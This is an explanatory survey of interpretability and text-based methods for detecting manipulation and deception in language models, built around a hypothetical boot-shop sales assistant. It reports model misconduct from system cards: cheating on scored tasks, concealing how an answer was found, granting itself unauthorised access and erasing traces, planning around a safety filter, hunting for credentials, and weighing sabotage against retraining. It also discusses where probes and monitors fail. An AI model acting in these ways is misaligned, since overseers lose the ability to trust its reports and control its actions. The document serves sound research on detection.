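Berger's proposal for future work is more promising for persuasion. Researchers could use one probe to read what the model represents as true and another to read what it represents the listener as believing, then look for replies that the model represents as creating a false belief. In the boot shop example, the assistant would represent both that a delivery is due tomorrow and that the customer will think this pair is her last chance. This method would catch misleading omissions, but not pressure that works through fear alone. Researchers would also have to show that the representation affects what the model writes.

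### Reading a reply and writing one

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on the activations of a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while it processed transcripts that a Gemini model had produced. The probe for falsified information reached an AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the falsified transcripts. GLM had no part in Gemini's decisions, so everything the probe used must have been available from the transcripts. A probe on the writing model's own activations could also score highly by using information from the text.

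A language model can have the same activations when it reads text as when it writes it, because it computes a token's activations from that token and the text before it. If an auditor reruns the boot assistant on its full prompt and reply, she gets the same activations as when it wrote the reply, apart from rounding. She would also get them if a salesperson had typed the same words in the assistant's place. The activations at "risk" therefore cannot show whether the assistant chose "Only two left, don't" or someone else supplied it.

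Running the probe at the end of the customer's message, before the reply begins, partly solves this problem because the assistant has not yet written any persuasive wording for the probe to detect. Anything the probe finds there must come from the prompt or from what the model has computed from it. An auditor could then compare conversations with similar customer messages and hidden instructions, and check whether the probe's score predicts which replies will be pushy.

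*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) identified a direction in models' activations as they judged whether a reply was deceptive, then tested whether the same direction was active when the models wrote deceptive replies. In one model, changing the prompt moved the probe's score just as far when both replies had the same label as when only one was deceptive. The probe's score during writing therefore gave no clear sign of deception in that model.

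### Representing an intention without acting on it

Even a probe that detects intent perfectly could be detecting the intent of someone other than the model. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, used activations from 12 models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but the intent was the user's. An assistant that reads a shop's instruction to "get her to buy today" could similarly represent the shop's intent, whether or not it goes along with it.

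Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, measured the difference between representing an intention and acting on it. In the study's invented messages, people shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse, and wanted either appreciation or criticism. The messages came in pairs that ended with the same sentences and differed only in what came before. A probe on Qwen 2.5 3B's activations just before the reply identified what the sender wanted every time, even with phrasings it had not seen in training. A classifier that used only the words did no better than chance on those phrasings.

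When the sender wanted appreciation, Qwen respected that wish only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Adding a direction that represents the wish to Qwen's activations raised the figure to 98%. The same probe worked on all six models that Kwon tested, but only three had a clear gap between what they represented and what they did. An assistant could similarly represent that the boot customer wants reassurance but pressure her anyway.

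*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes a case closer to the sales target. The researchers gave models a hint about which answer to choose, then probed the activations at the end of the models' written reasoning. For the Qwen and Gemma models, a probe correctly identified the answer the hint favoured more than 86% of the time, including when the model chose another answer. A probe might likewise detect the sales target in an assistant that ignores it.

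Researchers usually check whether a direction matters by steering with it, but the result depends on what they measure. When Bajwa and Poesio added their deception directions to Llama, the model became more likely to call an honest transcript deceptive, but its own replies hardly became more deceptive, as judged by another model. For sycophancy and for recognising high-stakes situations, steering also worked best at layers well before the one where detection worked best. In Kwon's study, too, the difference of means at the layer where the probe did best failed to steer the replies, while a logistic regression direction from a later layer succeeded.

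These results complicate the planted test of intent, which compares an assistant trained to get sales with one trained only to copy the wording. A probe would probably tell the two apart almost perfectly, but this would be little evidence that it had detected intent, because any two rounds of fine-tuning may leave traces that a probe can find. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that a probe separated two versions of a model at 0.99–1.00 even though their training had nothing to do with honesty.

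A better test would compare a single assistant with itself. Following Ward and colleagues' test, the auditor could record its activations just before the reply, both when the sale is still open and when it is already settled, and look for a direction that separates the two. Varied notes and the newsletter control would again guard against a probe that only detects her wording. She could then keep the sale open, shift the activations along that direction to their settled-sale values, and check whether the scarcity line becomes less likely. If it did, and shifts of the same size in random directions had no such effect, she would have evidence that the assistant represents the open sale and that this representation affects its wording.

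## Internal features linked to manipulation in deployed models

Training a probe to detect manipulation requires labeled examples, and researchers have few trustworthy examples of a model trying to manipulate someone. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by finding recurring directions in a model's activations, called features, without labels. Researchers then work out what each feature seems to represent. Anthropic has used these features to monitor its Claude models during training, and features that it associates with manipulation and concealment were active in several troubling episodes.

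### How a feature gets its label

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time. It approximates the activations h at one token as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, each f is how active that feature is at this token, and b is the same for every token. Training keeps all but a few of the f values at zero. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used autoencoders with roughly 16,000 to 65,000 features for a single layer.

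Suppose the boot assistant had only two activations, with values (5, 4) at the word "risk". An autoencoder that had learned the direction (1, 0) for pressure and (0.6, 0.8) for stock levels would rebuild them as 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8), so pressure would be 2 and stock levels 5. Another autoencoder, with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), would rebuild the same activations with feature values of 5 and 4. The features therefore depend partly on the autoencoder. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite earlier work that found no basic set of features that stays the same when an autoencoder can learn more features.

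To label a feature, a researcher or a language model usually reads the texts that activate it most and writes a short description of what they share. The texts behind the label "sales pressure" involve sales pressure, but they could be advertisements, complaints about advertisements or advice on how to resist them.

### Giving credit to features instead of words

Input attribution divides the credit for an output among the words of the prompt, and similar arithmetic works on features. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, describe a simple version that compares two runs of the model:

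score = (a − a₀) × ∂F/∂a

Here, a is the feature's activation on the prompt under study, a₀ is its activation on a comparison prompt, and F is the output to explain. The last term is the gradient of F with respect to that feature. One backward pass gives the gradients for every feature, while testing the features directly would require replacing each one in turn and rerunning the model.

For the boot reply, F could be the log-odds of the scarcity line over a neutral one, and the comparison prompt could include the note that the sale is already settled. In an example with invented numbers, a feature for closing sales has an activation of 4 on the original prompt and 1 on the comparison prompt, with a gradient of 0.5, so it scores (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.5. A feature for stock levels has an activation of 6 on both prompts, so it scores 0, even if the assistant could not have written the line without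 it. A comparison prompt that left out the stock list would probably reverse the ranking.

The auditor can change a fact about consequences and look for what changed inside the model, which is an advantage over scoring words. Feature scores are only estimates, though, because the gradient at one point can miss a decisive feature, just as it can miss a decisive word. High scores can also mislead, as *LLM Forensics* found in late layers.

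Arora and colleagues' own method learns a ranking instead. It repeatedly picks a number k, keeps roughly the k highest-ranked components unchanged, and moves the others toward their values from the comparison prompt. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the original output. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not cover this method, because the training optimises directly for the question of interest. The method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The tasks were grammar, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how well the method would find the features behind a choice of tone.

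### Manipulation features in Claude Mythos Preview

The most detailed evidence from a commercial model is in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. It then used software-generated pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. In some cases, it also used gradient attribution to identify which features had influenced an output.

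During the later stages of training, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. It flagged a transcript if that maximum was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. With this threshold, each feature would flag about one in a hundred new transcripts even if they were just like the calibration set.

A Claude-based system sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction about it. Researchers then read the most worrying of the rest. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored, which it eventually found. In another, a feature for guilt and shame was active while the model emptied some files because a bug had left it without a tool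 for deleting them. This workaround was valid, so the feature was not a reliable sign of wrongdoing.

Anthropic also examined two cover-ups from its own staff's coding sessions. In one, the instructions told the model not to read certain records that contained the answer to its task. It accidentally wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that answer without disclosing how it had found it, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look less suspicious. The active features changed as the episode went on:

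| What the model was doing | Concerning features active |
|---|---|
| Writing the search that exposed the answer | None |
| Noticing that it had the answer | Cheating, privileged information, "point of no return" |
| Reasoning that it had not meant to find it | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" |
| Choosing the margin of error | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

The margin of error is the closest thing to persuasive framing in the system card, because the model chose how to present a number for its effect on readers. This was clear without the features, since the model had written in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The features mainly add evidence about timing. They were absent during the search, which supports the view that the exposure was an accident. That support is fairly weak, because an autoencoder may have no feature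 for the relevant concept. When Anthropic later studied whether Claude Mythos 5 represented being graded, other methods detected it but sparse autoencoder features did not.

In the second cover-up, the model gave itself access it was not supposed to have and then removed the traces. It wrote, plausibly, that the removal would keep later file comparisons clean. The strategic manipulation feature and one for concealed or deceptive actions were active as it did so. The features are more informative here because the text gave an innocent explanation, but that also leaves less evidence to check them against.

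Both episodes came from early versions of the model, and Anthropic had not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version. In both, the model was working with files and code, so neither shows which features would be active while a model persuades a customer. Anthropic also chose these episodes because they were alarming, so they don't show how often the same features are active in innocent work.

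### Descriptions of activations in ordinary language

Anthropic also trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to read the activations at a single token and write a short description of them. It calls this tool an *activation verbalizer*. During the second cover-up, one description was "cleanup to avoid detection".

A description like that is much easier to understand than a list of features, but it can include details the verbalizer made up. Anthropic treats a concept as solidly supported if it keeps coming up, especially at several tokens. Checking for repetition helps filter out random errors, but it helps less if the verbalizer picks up the kind of scene from the activations and fills in the same likely story each time.

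Anthropic used a newer version of the tool in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, and gave a stronger warning. The descriptions show that the model associates its situation with a concept, but not that it is reasoning about that concept or acting on it.

Two of the June examples show why the distinction matters. In one, Mythos 5 described an image in detail although a placeholder had replaced it, and the verbalizer repeatedly described the model as making things up. This is useful evidence about deception because the reply gave no sign of the fabrication and anyone could confirm that there was no image. In the other, a tester asked the model to consent to retraining. It calmly declined and said it would not sabotage anything, but the verbalizer's descriptions of the same tokens mentioned weighing sabotage. The model's behaviour showed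 no serious resistance, and Anthropic cautions that the conversation was already about the model's autonomy, so the verbalizer might have produced such phrases even if the model had no such inclination.

The April card also includes a test that resembles the boot shop test. In the system prompt, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to act as a consumer assistant called Aria and to work sponsored products into its answers without saying they were sponsored. A user then asked cooking questions, and Anthropic read the model's activations just before each reply. The reported descriptions of these activations were about being tested, including "Evaluating an assistant's authenticity", but the replies did not mention a test.

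This makes it harder to study persuasion with invented sales chats, because the model may detect that they are artificial. About 7.6% of the model's turns in Anthropic's automated behaviour tests showed signs of such detection, compared with about 0.3% in real coding sessions at the company. An auditor would do better to use activations from the boot shop's real conversations, with customers' permission.

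### Asking the model whether it meant to

An auditor could ask the assistant whether it meant to write "don't risk it" instead of training another model to describe the activations. The answer would be useful only if it depended on what happened inside the assistant before it wrote the line. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this kind of dependence in Claude models.

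Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically said it was an accident. Lindsey repeated the test after adding a direction that represents "bread" to the activations on the original sentence, before the forced answer. Claude Opus 4.1 called the answer an accident less often, and in some cases it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

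The controls make a simple explanation less likely. Adding the direction for a different word was meant to rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect. Adding the right direction after the forced answer did not have a similar effect. Opus 4.1 was apparently comparing the word with something it had computed earlier. Shkolnikov's models, by contrast, gave reasons for secret choices that they could not have made at the time they stated.

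But the model was also wrong. It accepted Lindsey's word as its own because Lindsey had planted the internal state that choosing the word would have produced. The experiment shows that a report of intention can depend on an internal state without being true. Lindsey found the ability to report internal states highly unreliable in general. In a related test, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named a planted concept only about 20% of the time, even with the layer and strength that worked best.

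"Intended" also has a narrower sense here than in Ward and colleagues' definition. The model judged whether a word fitted what it had been about to say, not how the word would affect a reader. The boot assistant could correctly report that "don't risk it" was its own line whether it used the line to make a sale or had only copied old sales chats.

### Recognising manipulation without aiming at it

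One Mythos Preview episode illustrates the difference between recognising something and aiming at it. A safety filter blocked a setting the model had put in a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a way around it. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active as it wrote the plan, though the text mentioned neither. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered its plan legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check but not a belief that doing so was wrong.

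A feature for sales pressure could be active in the boot assistant when it reads the instruction to get the customer to buy today, when it decides not to pressure her, or when she asks whether this is a sales trick. It would probably also be active when the assistant writes "don't risk it", whether it was exploiting her anxiety or only matching the tone of the conversation. The assistant has to represent sales pressure in all of these cases, but only exploiting her anxiety requires an aim. To identify that case, an auditor would need to compare conversations in which the sale is open with ones in which it is settled, as with a probe, and then run a steering test.

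### Turning a feature up or down

Anthropic found that steering with more of a feature linked to forbidden actions often fails to produce more of those actions. In one session, Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it had not been given. When researchers turned down a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model did not consider the search and did its task by ordinary means. When they turned the feature up moderately, the search also became less common, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused.

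In some other settings, turning such a feature up a little made the bad action more likely, and turning it up further made the model refuse. Anthropic suggests that this happens because these features represent both the act and a sense that it is bad, and that the second prevents the act only at high strengths. In support, it reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the risky-code feature all represented negative, agitated emotions, though the similarity was slight, at most 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

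An auditor who amplified a manipulation feature in the boot assistant might therefore get a gentler reply. That would not show that the feature played no part in the original pressure. It would help to amplify and suppress the feature at several strengths and to read the replies, since a count of pushy replies may not distinguish a refusal from an ordinary calm answer.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a related problem with labels. Researchers commonly check a label by steering with the labeled feature alone at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also varied the strength, steered with several features together, and compared the results with random directions. They worked mainly with two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B.

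One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on sentences in which a model says it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. The strongest positive steering reduced this to zero. At half that strength, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving the disclaimer, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. In Gemma, steering a similar feature replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent. Each feature's label described where it was normally active, but not all the effects of steering it.

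This kind of switch may not be common. A search through 50 Qwen features found no other coherent case, though the researchers think the steering had already damaged the text at the strengths where the voice changed. Standard checks for loops and abnormal length missed this damage in replies whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as usual. If steering made the boot assistant sound less pushy, the reason might simply be that its language had become poorer.

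Testing features one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three filled both with placeholder words. Suppressing the three together produced clear placeholder text in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. An auditor who suppressed the boot assistant's features one by one could therefore wrongly rule them all out.

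### Following a concept through the model

Looking at a feature in one layer does not show where it came from or what it leads to. *Transcoders* resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce the computation that part of a layer performs, so researchers can use them to link features across layers. These links form an *attribution graph*, a map of which features influenced which others between the prompt and the output.

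Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, used these graphs on Qwen3-4B. Each of their 100 prompts contained a secret string, an instruction to keep it hidden, and a user's request for it. They started from words such as "hidden" and "confidential", followed the graph towards the output, and noted features related to secrecy or negation. They kept the 112 features for which steering reversed the model's behaviour in at least one prompt.

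They then steered with the ten most frequent features together by adding or subtracting five times each feature's activation. Subtracting made the model reveal every string it had kept secret. Adding was less effective. It stopped the model from revealing 21% of the strings it had previously revealed, but it also made the model reveal half of those it had kept secret. The last result looks a little like Anthropic's finding that turning up a feature can suppress the behavior it is linked to, though such a large change could also disrupt the model in other ways.

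Two features, one for secrets and one for obscuring information, had the most connections to the others. Subtracting these two revealed all the hidden strings, compared with an average of 45.8% for other pairs from the top ten. That result is fairly convincing, because a broken model would be unlikely to print the right string. The opposite result is less convincing, because Lim and colleagues counted every reply without the string as deceptive, which would include nonsense.

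Lim and colleagues define deception as withholding information because of an explicit instruction, and their model was following one. A model can refuse to reveal a password without giving anyone a false belief. The features might help identify an assistant that conceals its sales target, but the search for them began from words about secrecy in the prompt, so it would not have found an assistant that learned without instruction not to mention tomorrow's delivery.

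Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, asked what makes a probe respond. They changed the usual attribution graph to explain the probe's score at one token instead of the score of the next token. This graph traces the features that made the concept detectable, whether or not the concept affected the next word. For each prompt, they built both kinds of graph and removed the features that appeared in only one of them.

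A toxicity probe on Gemma 2 2B gave an average score of 102.5. Removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the score to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the next-token graph changed the token every time and left the score at 101.8. The two effects were less separate for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25% of cases. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, removing the probe's features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

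Part of this result follows from the method, since each group consists of features that the other graph left out. The result still shows that the internal signal a probe detects can be largely separate from the computation that picks the next word. A probe for sales pressure could give the boot assistant a high score because of features that don't influence what it writes. The auditor would need to examine the features that appear in both graphs. They would also have to follow those features through the whole scarcity line, because Palit and colleagues tested only one token at a time.

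### Wording that depends on a grader

One experiment in the June card comes closer to persuasive framing than any of the flagged episodes. In some training tasks, another model graded Claude's coding work, and the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that Claude often represented the grader without mentioning it. Some descriptions also suggested that Claude was considering how the grader would interpret its actions.

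Anthropic tested whether representing a grader affected Claude's wording. Researchers took Claude's activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and compared them with its activations for versions of the phrase that added a grade or a judge to exploit. They used the differences to steer Claude away from representing a grader. As a control, they made a steering direction from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

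Steering away from the grader reduced three habits in Claude's messages to users: presenting minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and announcing that it was following instructions. It also lowered the grades. The steering affected how Claude presented its work more than it affected the solutions. A representation of the audience therefore seems to have influenced that presentation, and an auditor would want to check for the same kind of influence in the boot assistant.

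It is still hard to tell whether Claude used this style to impress the grader or out of habit. Training had rewarded the style in tasks that looked a certain way, so Claude could have learned to use it whenever a task looked like training. Another of Anthropic's results suggests this. Rewriting the training prompts to resemble real use made the habits less common, but made Claude only modestly less likely to represent a grader. The experiments also used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released. A version of Ward and colleagues' test could help distinguish the two explanations. If Claude was trying to impress the grader, telling it in the prompt that the grade was already final should make it stop using the style. If the style was a habit triggered by the look of the task, Claude should keep using it.

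According to the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's monitoring found no long-running strategic deception. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the card, reports that the analysis of activations again found that the model knowingly fabricated information and was aware of being tested without saying so. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test had become too easy. The review argues that Anthropic should treat the model as having crossed the threshold until it can show otherwise.

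For the boot shop, the more relevant finding is that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts instructing it to assert things it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. If the shop's assistant claimed that only two pairs were left when its prompt listed two hundred, that would be a good test case for these tools, because the auditor would know both the truth and who had asked for the lie.

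## Comparing the tools on the same outputs and when manipulation is rare

Most studies so far have each tested one kind of tool on their own data, so their scores are hard to compare. A few have run several tools on the same outputs. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) compared how word counts, activations and attention patterns predict when a model settles on deceiving someone.

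### Finding the sentence that commits a model to deception

Merrill and Srivastava used four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer: R1-Distill Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B. They put the models in five situations where deception is advantageous, including a card game and a salary negotiation. In the situation closest to the boot shop, the model plays a used-car seller whose goal is to close the sale at the asking price. The model has a private list of the car's defects and chooses whether to disclose or conceal each one the buyer asks about, such as an oil leak. The prompt contains no instruction to deceive, but it names concealment as one of two permitted actions.

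To find where the model decided to deceive, the researchers cut its reasoning off after different sentences, let the model finish it 50 times from each point, and counted the deceptive endings. They classified a sentence as committing the model to deception if including it raised the share of deceptive endings by more than 30 percentage points, which is about three standard errors with 50 samples.

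Suppose the boot assistant's reasoning includes "She's worried about the price" followed by "Scarcity might tip her." If 10 of 50 endings (20%) are pushy when the reasoning is cut just before the scarcity sentence, and 40 of 50 (80%) are pushy when it is cut just after, then that sentence commits the assistant to applying pressure.

A commitment sentence appeared in 16% of GPT-OSS-20B's deceptive traces, compared with 58% of Qwen-7B's. In traces without one, the probability of deception may have risen gradually, or may already have been high because of the prompt.

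The researchers then trained classifiers to recognise commitment sentences in some situations and tested them on others. The table gives AUROC ranges across the four models. The attention measures mainly track how much the model draws on the current sentence compared with earlier text, and how sharply that balance changes.

| Signal | Trained on four situations, tested on the fifth | Trained on one, tested on the others |
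|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.47–0.54 | 0.46–0.53 |
| Raw activations | 0.65–0.71 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Attention patterns | 0.64–0.73 | 0.62–0.69 |
| Attention and compressed activations | 0.70–0.76 | 0.65–0.71 |

The internal signals carry over better than word counts, but word counts are a weak baseline because the vocabulary of commitment changes with the situation, from "commission" for a financial adviser to "conceal" for a car seller. People could often follow the reasoning despite these changes. When Merrill and Srivastava showed crowdworkers 100 excerpts that ended just before the commitment sentence, the majority predicted deception in 26% of cases. Including the sentence raised this to 79%. All of the excerpts came from traces that ended in deception, so the test could not measure false alarms, but it suggests that a good reader would have been a stronger baseline.

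### What attribution patching adds to prediction

To find out which parts of the model help to cause the deception, Merrill and Srivastava took the reasoning up to a commitment sentence and compared two continuations, one deceptive and one honest. They then used *attribution patching* to estimate what would happen if each attention head had its activations from the honest continuation while the model processed the deceptive sentence:

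score = Σ (zᴴ − zᴰ) · ∂m/∂zᴰ

Here zᴴ and zᴰ are the head's honest and deceptive activations at each token, and m measures how unlikely the deceptive sentence is under the model. A high score predicts that the swap would make that sentence less likely. The score is only an estimate from gradients, so the researchers also made the swap for the highest-scoring heads.

They chose the heads using only the card game, and needed between 8 heads in Llama-8B and 128 in GPT-OSS-20B. Swapping these heads in the other situations lowered the average probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens by 31–77%. Swapping the same number of random heads lowered it by at most 14% in the three R1-Distill models and about 30% in GPT-OSS-20B.

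A stricter control replaced the selected heads' activations with ones from unrelated deceptive sentences. In Qwen-7B, this lowered the probability by 19%, compared with 53% for honest activations, so the honest content mattered. In GPT-OSS-20B, deceptive activations lowered it by 69% and honest ones by 77%, which suggests that most of the effect came from disrupting those heads rather than from the honest content.

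Making one exact sentence less likely also doesn't stop a model from deceiving with different wording. The more useful test steered Qwen-7B towards the honest activations for 50 tokens and then let it finish. The share of deceptive endings fell from 63.0% to 51.9%, which is modest evidence that the selected heads influence what the model does.

Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels record deceptive actions, not intent. When the model guides someone through a maze, for example, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model made a mistake. They also didn't test whether the deception stopped when the incentive was removed. An auditor of the boot assistant could do that by locating the commitment sentence and repeating the procedure with the sale already settled. If the jump after "Scarcity might tip her" disappeared, this would suggest that the prospect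 of a sale influenced the assistant before it wrote its reply.

### Probes against a reader of the same transcript

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a stronger kind of text detector, a language model that reads the transcript. The researchers gave AI agents ordinary computer tasks and told some to carry out a hidden side task as well. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not requested, inserted "Yes" and "No" as answers, and compared the probe's scores for the two.

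On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. On another, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The text monitors were given the agents' actions but not their reasoning. When the misbehaviour is visible in the actions, using activations instead of text apparently adds little accuracy, though a probe takes far less compute to run.

The advantage was much larger when the text alone could not show whether a model was lying. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to have it. The transcripts had the same structure, so a text monitor could not tell the lies from the honest denials. A probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest answers. The researchers had trained the probe on a broad collection of other falsehoods, so it had little chance to learn to recognize the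 lying model by traces of its fine-tuning.

The new probes are a considerable improvement on earlier detectors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises a test of seven kinds of lie in which every detector did worst on lies that could not be identified from the transcript alone. The new probes also worked in the hidden-goal setting where Cooney, Africa and Irving's probes had failed.

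Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their probes to detect statements the model believes are false. They explicitly exclude deceptive intent and misleading statements that are true, so the probes would miss a truthful "Only two left."

### Text detectors and ten kinds of hidden intention

Srivastav and colleagues tested whether text alone can reveal a wider range of influence. They defined ten categories of hidden intention:

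- strategic vagueness
- unjustified claims of authority
- excessive caution
- invented consensus
- unsafe coding practices
- commercial manipulation
- political manipulation
- reinforcing a user's existing views
- emotional manipulation
- disinformation and bias

They wrote 400 prompts for each category and instructed two small models to display that category's behaviour on a particular topic. In the commercial category, for example, the model promoted Mercedes whenever a user asked about cars. In a separate set, it promoted Lenovo whenever a user asked about laptops. They intended the behaviour to be obvious, and half of the 4,000 prompts triggered a hidden intention.

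Conventional classifiers did very well on familiar topics but badly on new ones. For several categories, their F1 score fell below 0.15 (out of 1) when the same intention appeared in an unfamiliar context. F1 combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right. The classifiers had mostly learned to recognize the topic, so they could flag a harmless answer to a question about cars.

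The researchers then asked language models to judge the replies. In their prompts, the researchers named the category to look for, gave all ten definitions, or asked about manipulation in general. The last two judges in the table are reasoning models.

| Judge | Category named | All ten definitions | General question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% missed, 10% false alarms | 9% missed, 29% false alarms | 20% missed, 19% false alarms |
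| GPT-5.4 | 18% missed, 11% false alarms | 18% missed, 21% false alarms | 27% missed, 10% false alarms |
| o3 | 22% missed, 10% false alarms | 33% missed, 13% false alarms | 52% missed, 3% false alarms |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% missed, 15% false alarms | not reported | 2% missed, 66% false alarms |

Neither reasoning nor a newer model reliably helped. The researchers read the reasoning of another judge, QwQ-32B, and found that it often explained manipulative replies away as harmless. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, because a reply could contain a different kind of influence from the one the researchers had planted. The missed cases are harder to explain this way. Most of these models date from 2025, so much newer judges might do better.

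When told what to look for, GPT-5.4 missed 6% of emotional manipulation but 51% of commercial manipulation. A judge may therefore catch an emotional appeal such as "Don't risk it" more easily than the perfunctory descriptions of rival books in the e-book experiment.

These results set a baseline for other tools to beat. They don't show that probes or internal features would do better, because Srivastav and colleagues tested only text detectors. The researchers' instructions supplied every hidden intention, so the results aren't evidence about the models' own aims.

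### When one reply in a thousand is manipulative

Test sets are often about half positive cases, but real manipulation may be much rarer. This matters because an auditor usually wants to know a detector's *precision*, the share of its flags that are right. Srivastav and colleagues calculate it as

precision = c × p / [c × p + f × (1 − p)]

where c is the share of manipulative replies the detector catches, f is the share of honest replies it wrongly flags, and p is the share of all replies that are manipulative.

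In an example with invented numbers, the boot assistant writes 100,000 replies, and 100 of them are manipulative. A detector catches 90% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It produces 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, so about 8% of its flags are right. On a test set with equal numbers of manipulative and honest replies, about 99% of the same detector's flags would be right. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, because AUROC does not depend on how common manipulation is.

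Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few cases. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest replies, about 47% of its flags would be right. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) reaches the same figure for a hypothetical defence against deception.

The auditor could also add a second detector with the original error rates and investigate only the replies that both flag. If the two make mistakes independently, both would flag 81 manipulative replies and about 10 honest ones. About 89% of the replies investigated would then be manipulative, but the auditor would miss 19 manipulative replies instead of 10.

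That improvement depends on the two detectors making independent errors. If the added detector repeated half of the original detector's false alarms, about 500 honest replies would remain flagged, and only 14% of the flags would be right. A text judge and a probe trained on that judge's labels could easily share false alarms, for example by both flagging every honest stock notice. The warehouse's stock records would be a more independent check on whether "Only two left" is true. The auditor could also rerun the 1,089 flagged conversations with the sale already settled, which would take much less compute than rerunning all 100,000.

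An auditor who wants to know only whether the sales target causes manipulation can compare how many replies the detector flags with and without the target, without identifying individual cases. She could have the assistant answer another 100,000 similar messages without the target. If all of those replies were honest, the detector would flag about 1,000 of them, compared with 1,089 when the target was present. That difference is only about two standard errors, so it would be weak evidence. If 1,000 of the replies written with the target were manipulative instead of 100, the detector would flag about 1,890, and the difference would be unmistakable.

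Manipulation may not be rare when a shop gives its assistant a sales target. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, an openly stated goal led open-source models to push the operator's option in more than half of their replies. Pushing an option isn't always manipulative, but if 10% of the boot assistant's replies were manipulative, 91% of the original detector's flags would be correct.

### Comparing a reply with its source facts

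A text detector can also check how a reply treats individual facts instead of judging the overall impression it gives. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models. One model splits the source material into single facts and weights each from 1 for background to 3 for facts that would change the reader's conclusion. Another scores the reply's treatment of each fact on four dimensions: leaving it out, distorting it, steering away from it, and obscuring it. Each score is 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1. The software averages the four scores for each fact, then takes a weighted average over all the facts.

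For the boot reply, the source facts might be the two pairs in stock, tomorrow's delivery, and the leather lining, with weights of 3, 3 and 1. If the reply treats the stock and the lining fairly, both score 0. The delivery might score 1 for omission, 0 for distortion, 0.66 for steering away and 0.33 for obscuring, which averages about 0.5. The overall index is then (3 × 0 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 7, or about 0.21. More usefully, the audit shows that the problem is the reply's omission of the delivery, which input attribution cannot show.

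DECOR does not require a theory of the assistant's intent. Cai and colleagues tested it on 600 scenarios in which DeepSeek-R1 faced pressure to mislead someone, and two experts labelled each reply. With GPT-4o as the scorer, DECOR had an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.899 for asking GPT-4o directly whether the reply was deceptive and 0.931 for the best rival method. The AUROC fell to 0.891 without the step that splits the material into facts. The full method reached 0.974 when Claude Opus 4.6 was the scorer.

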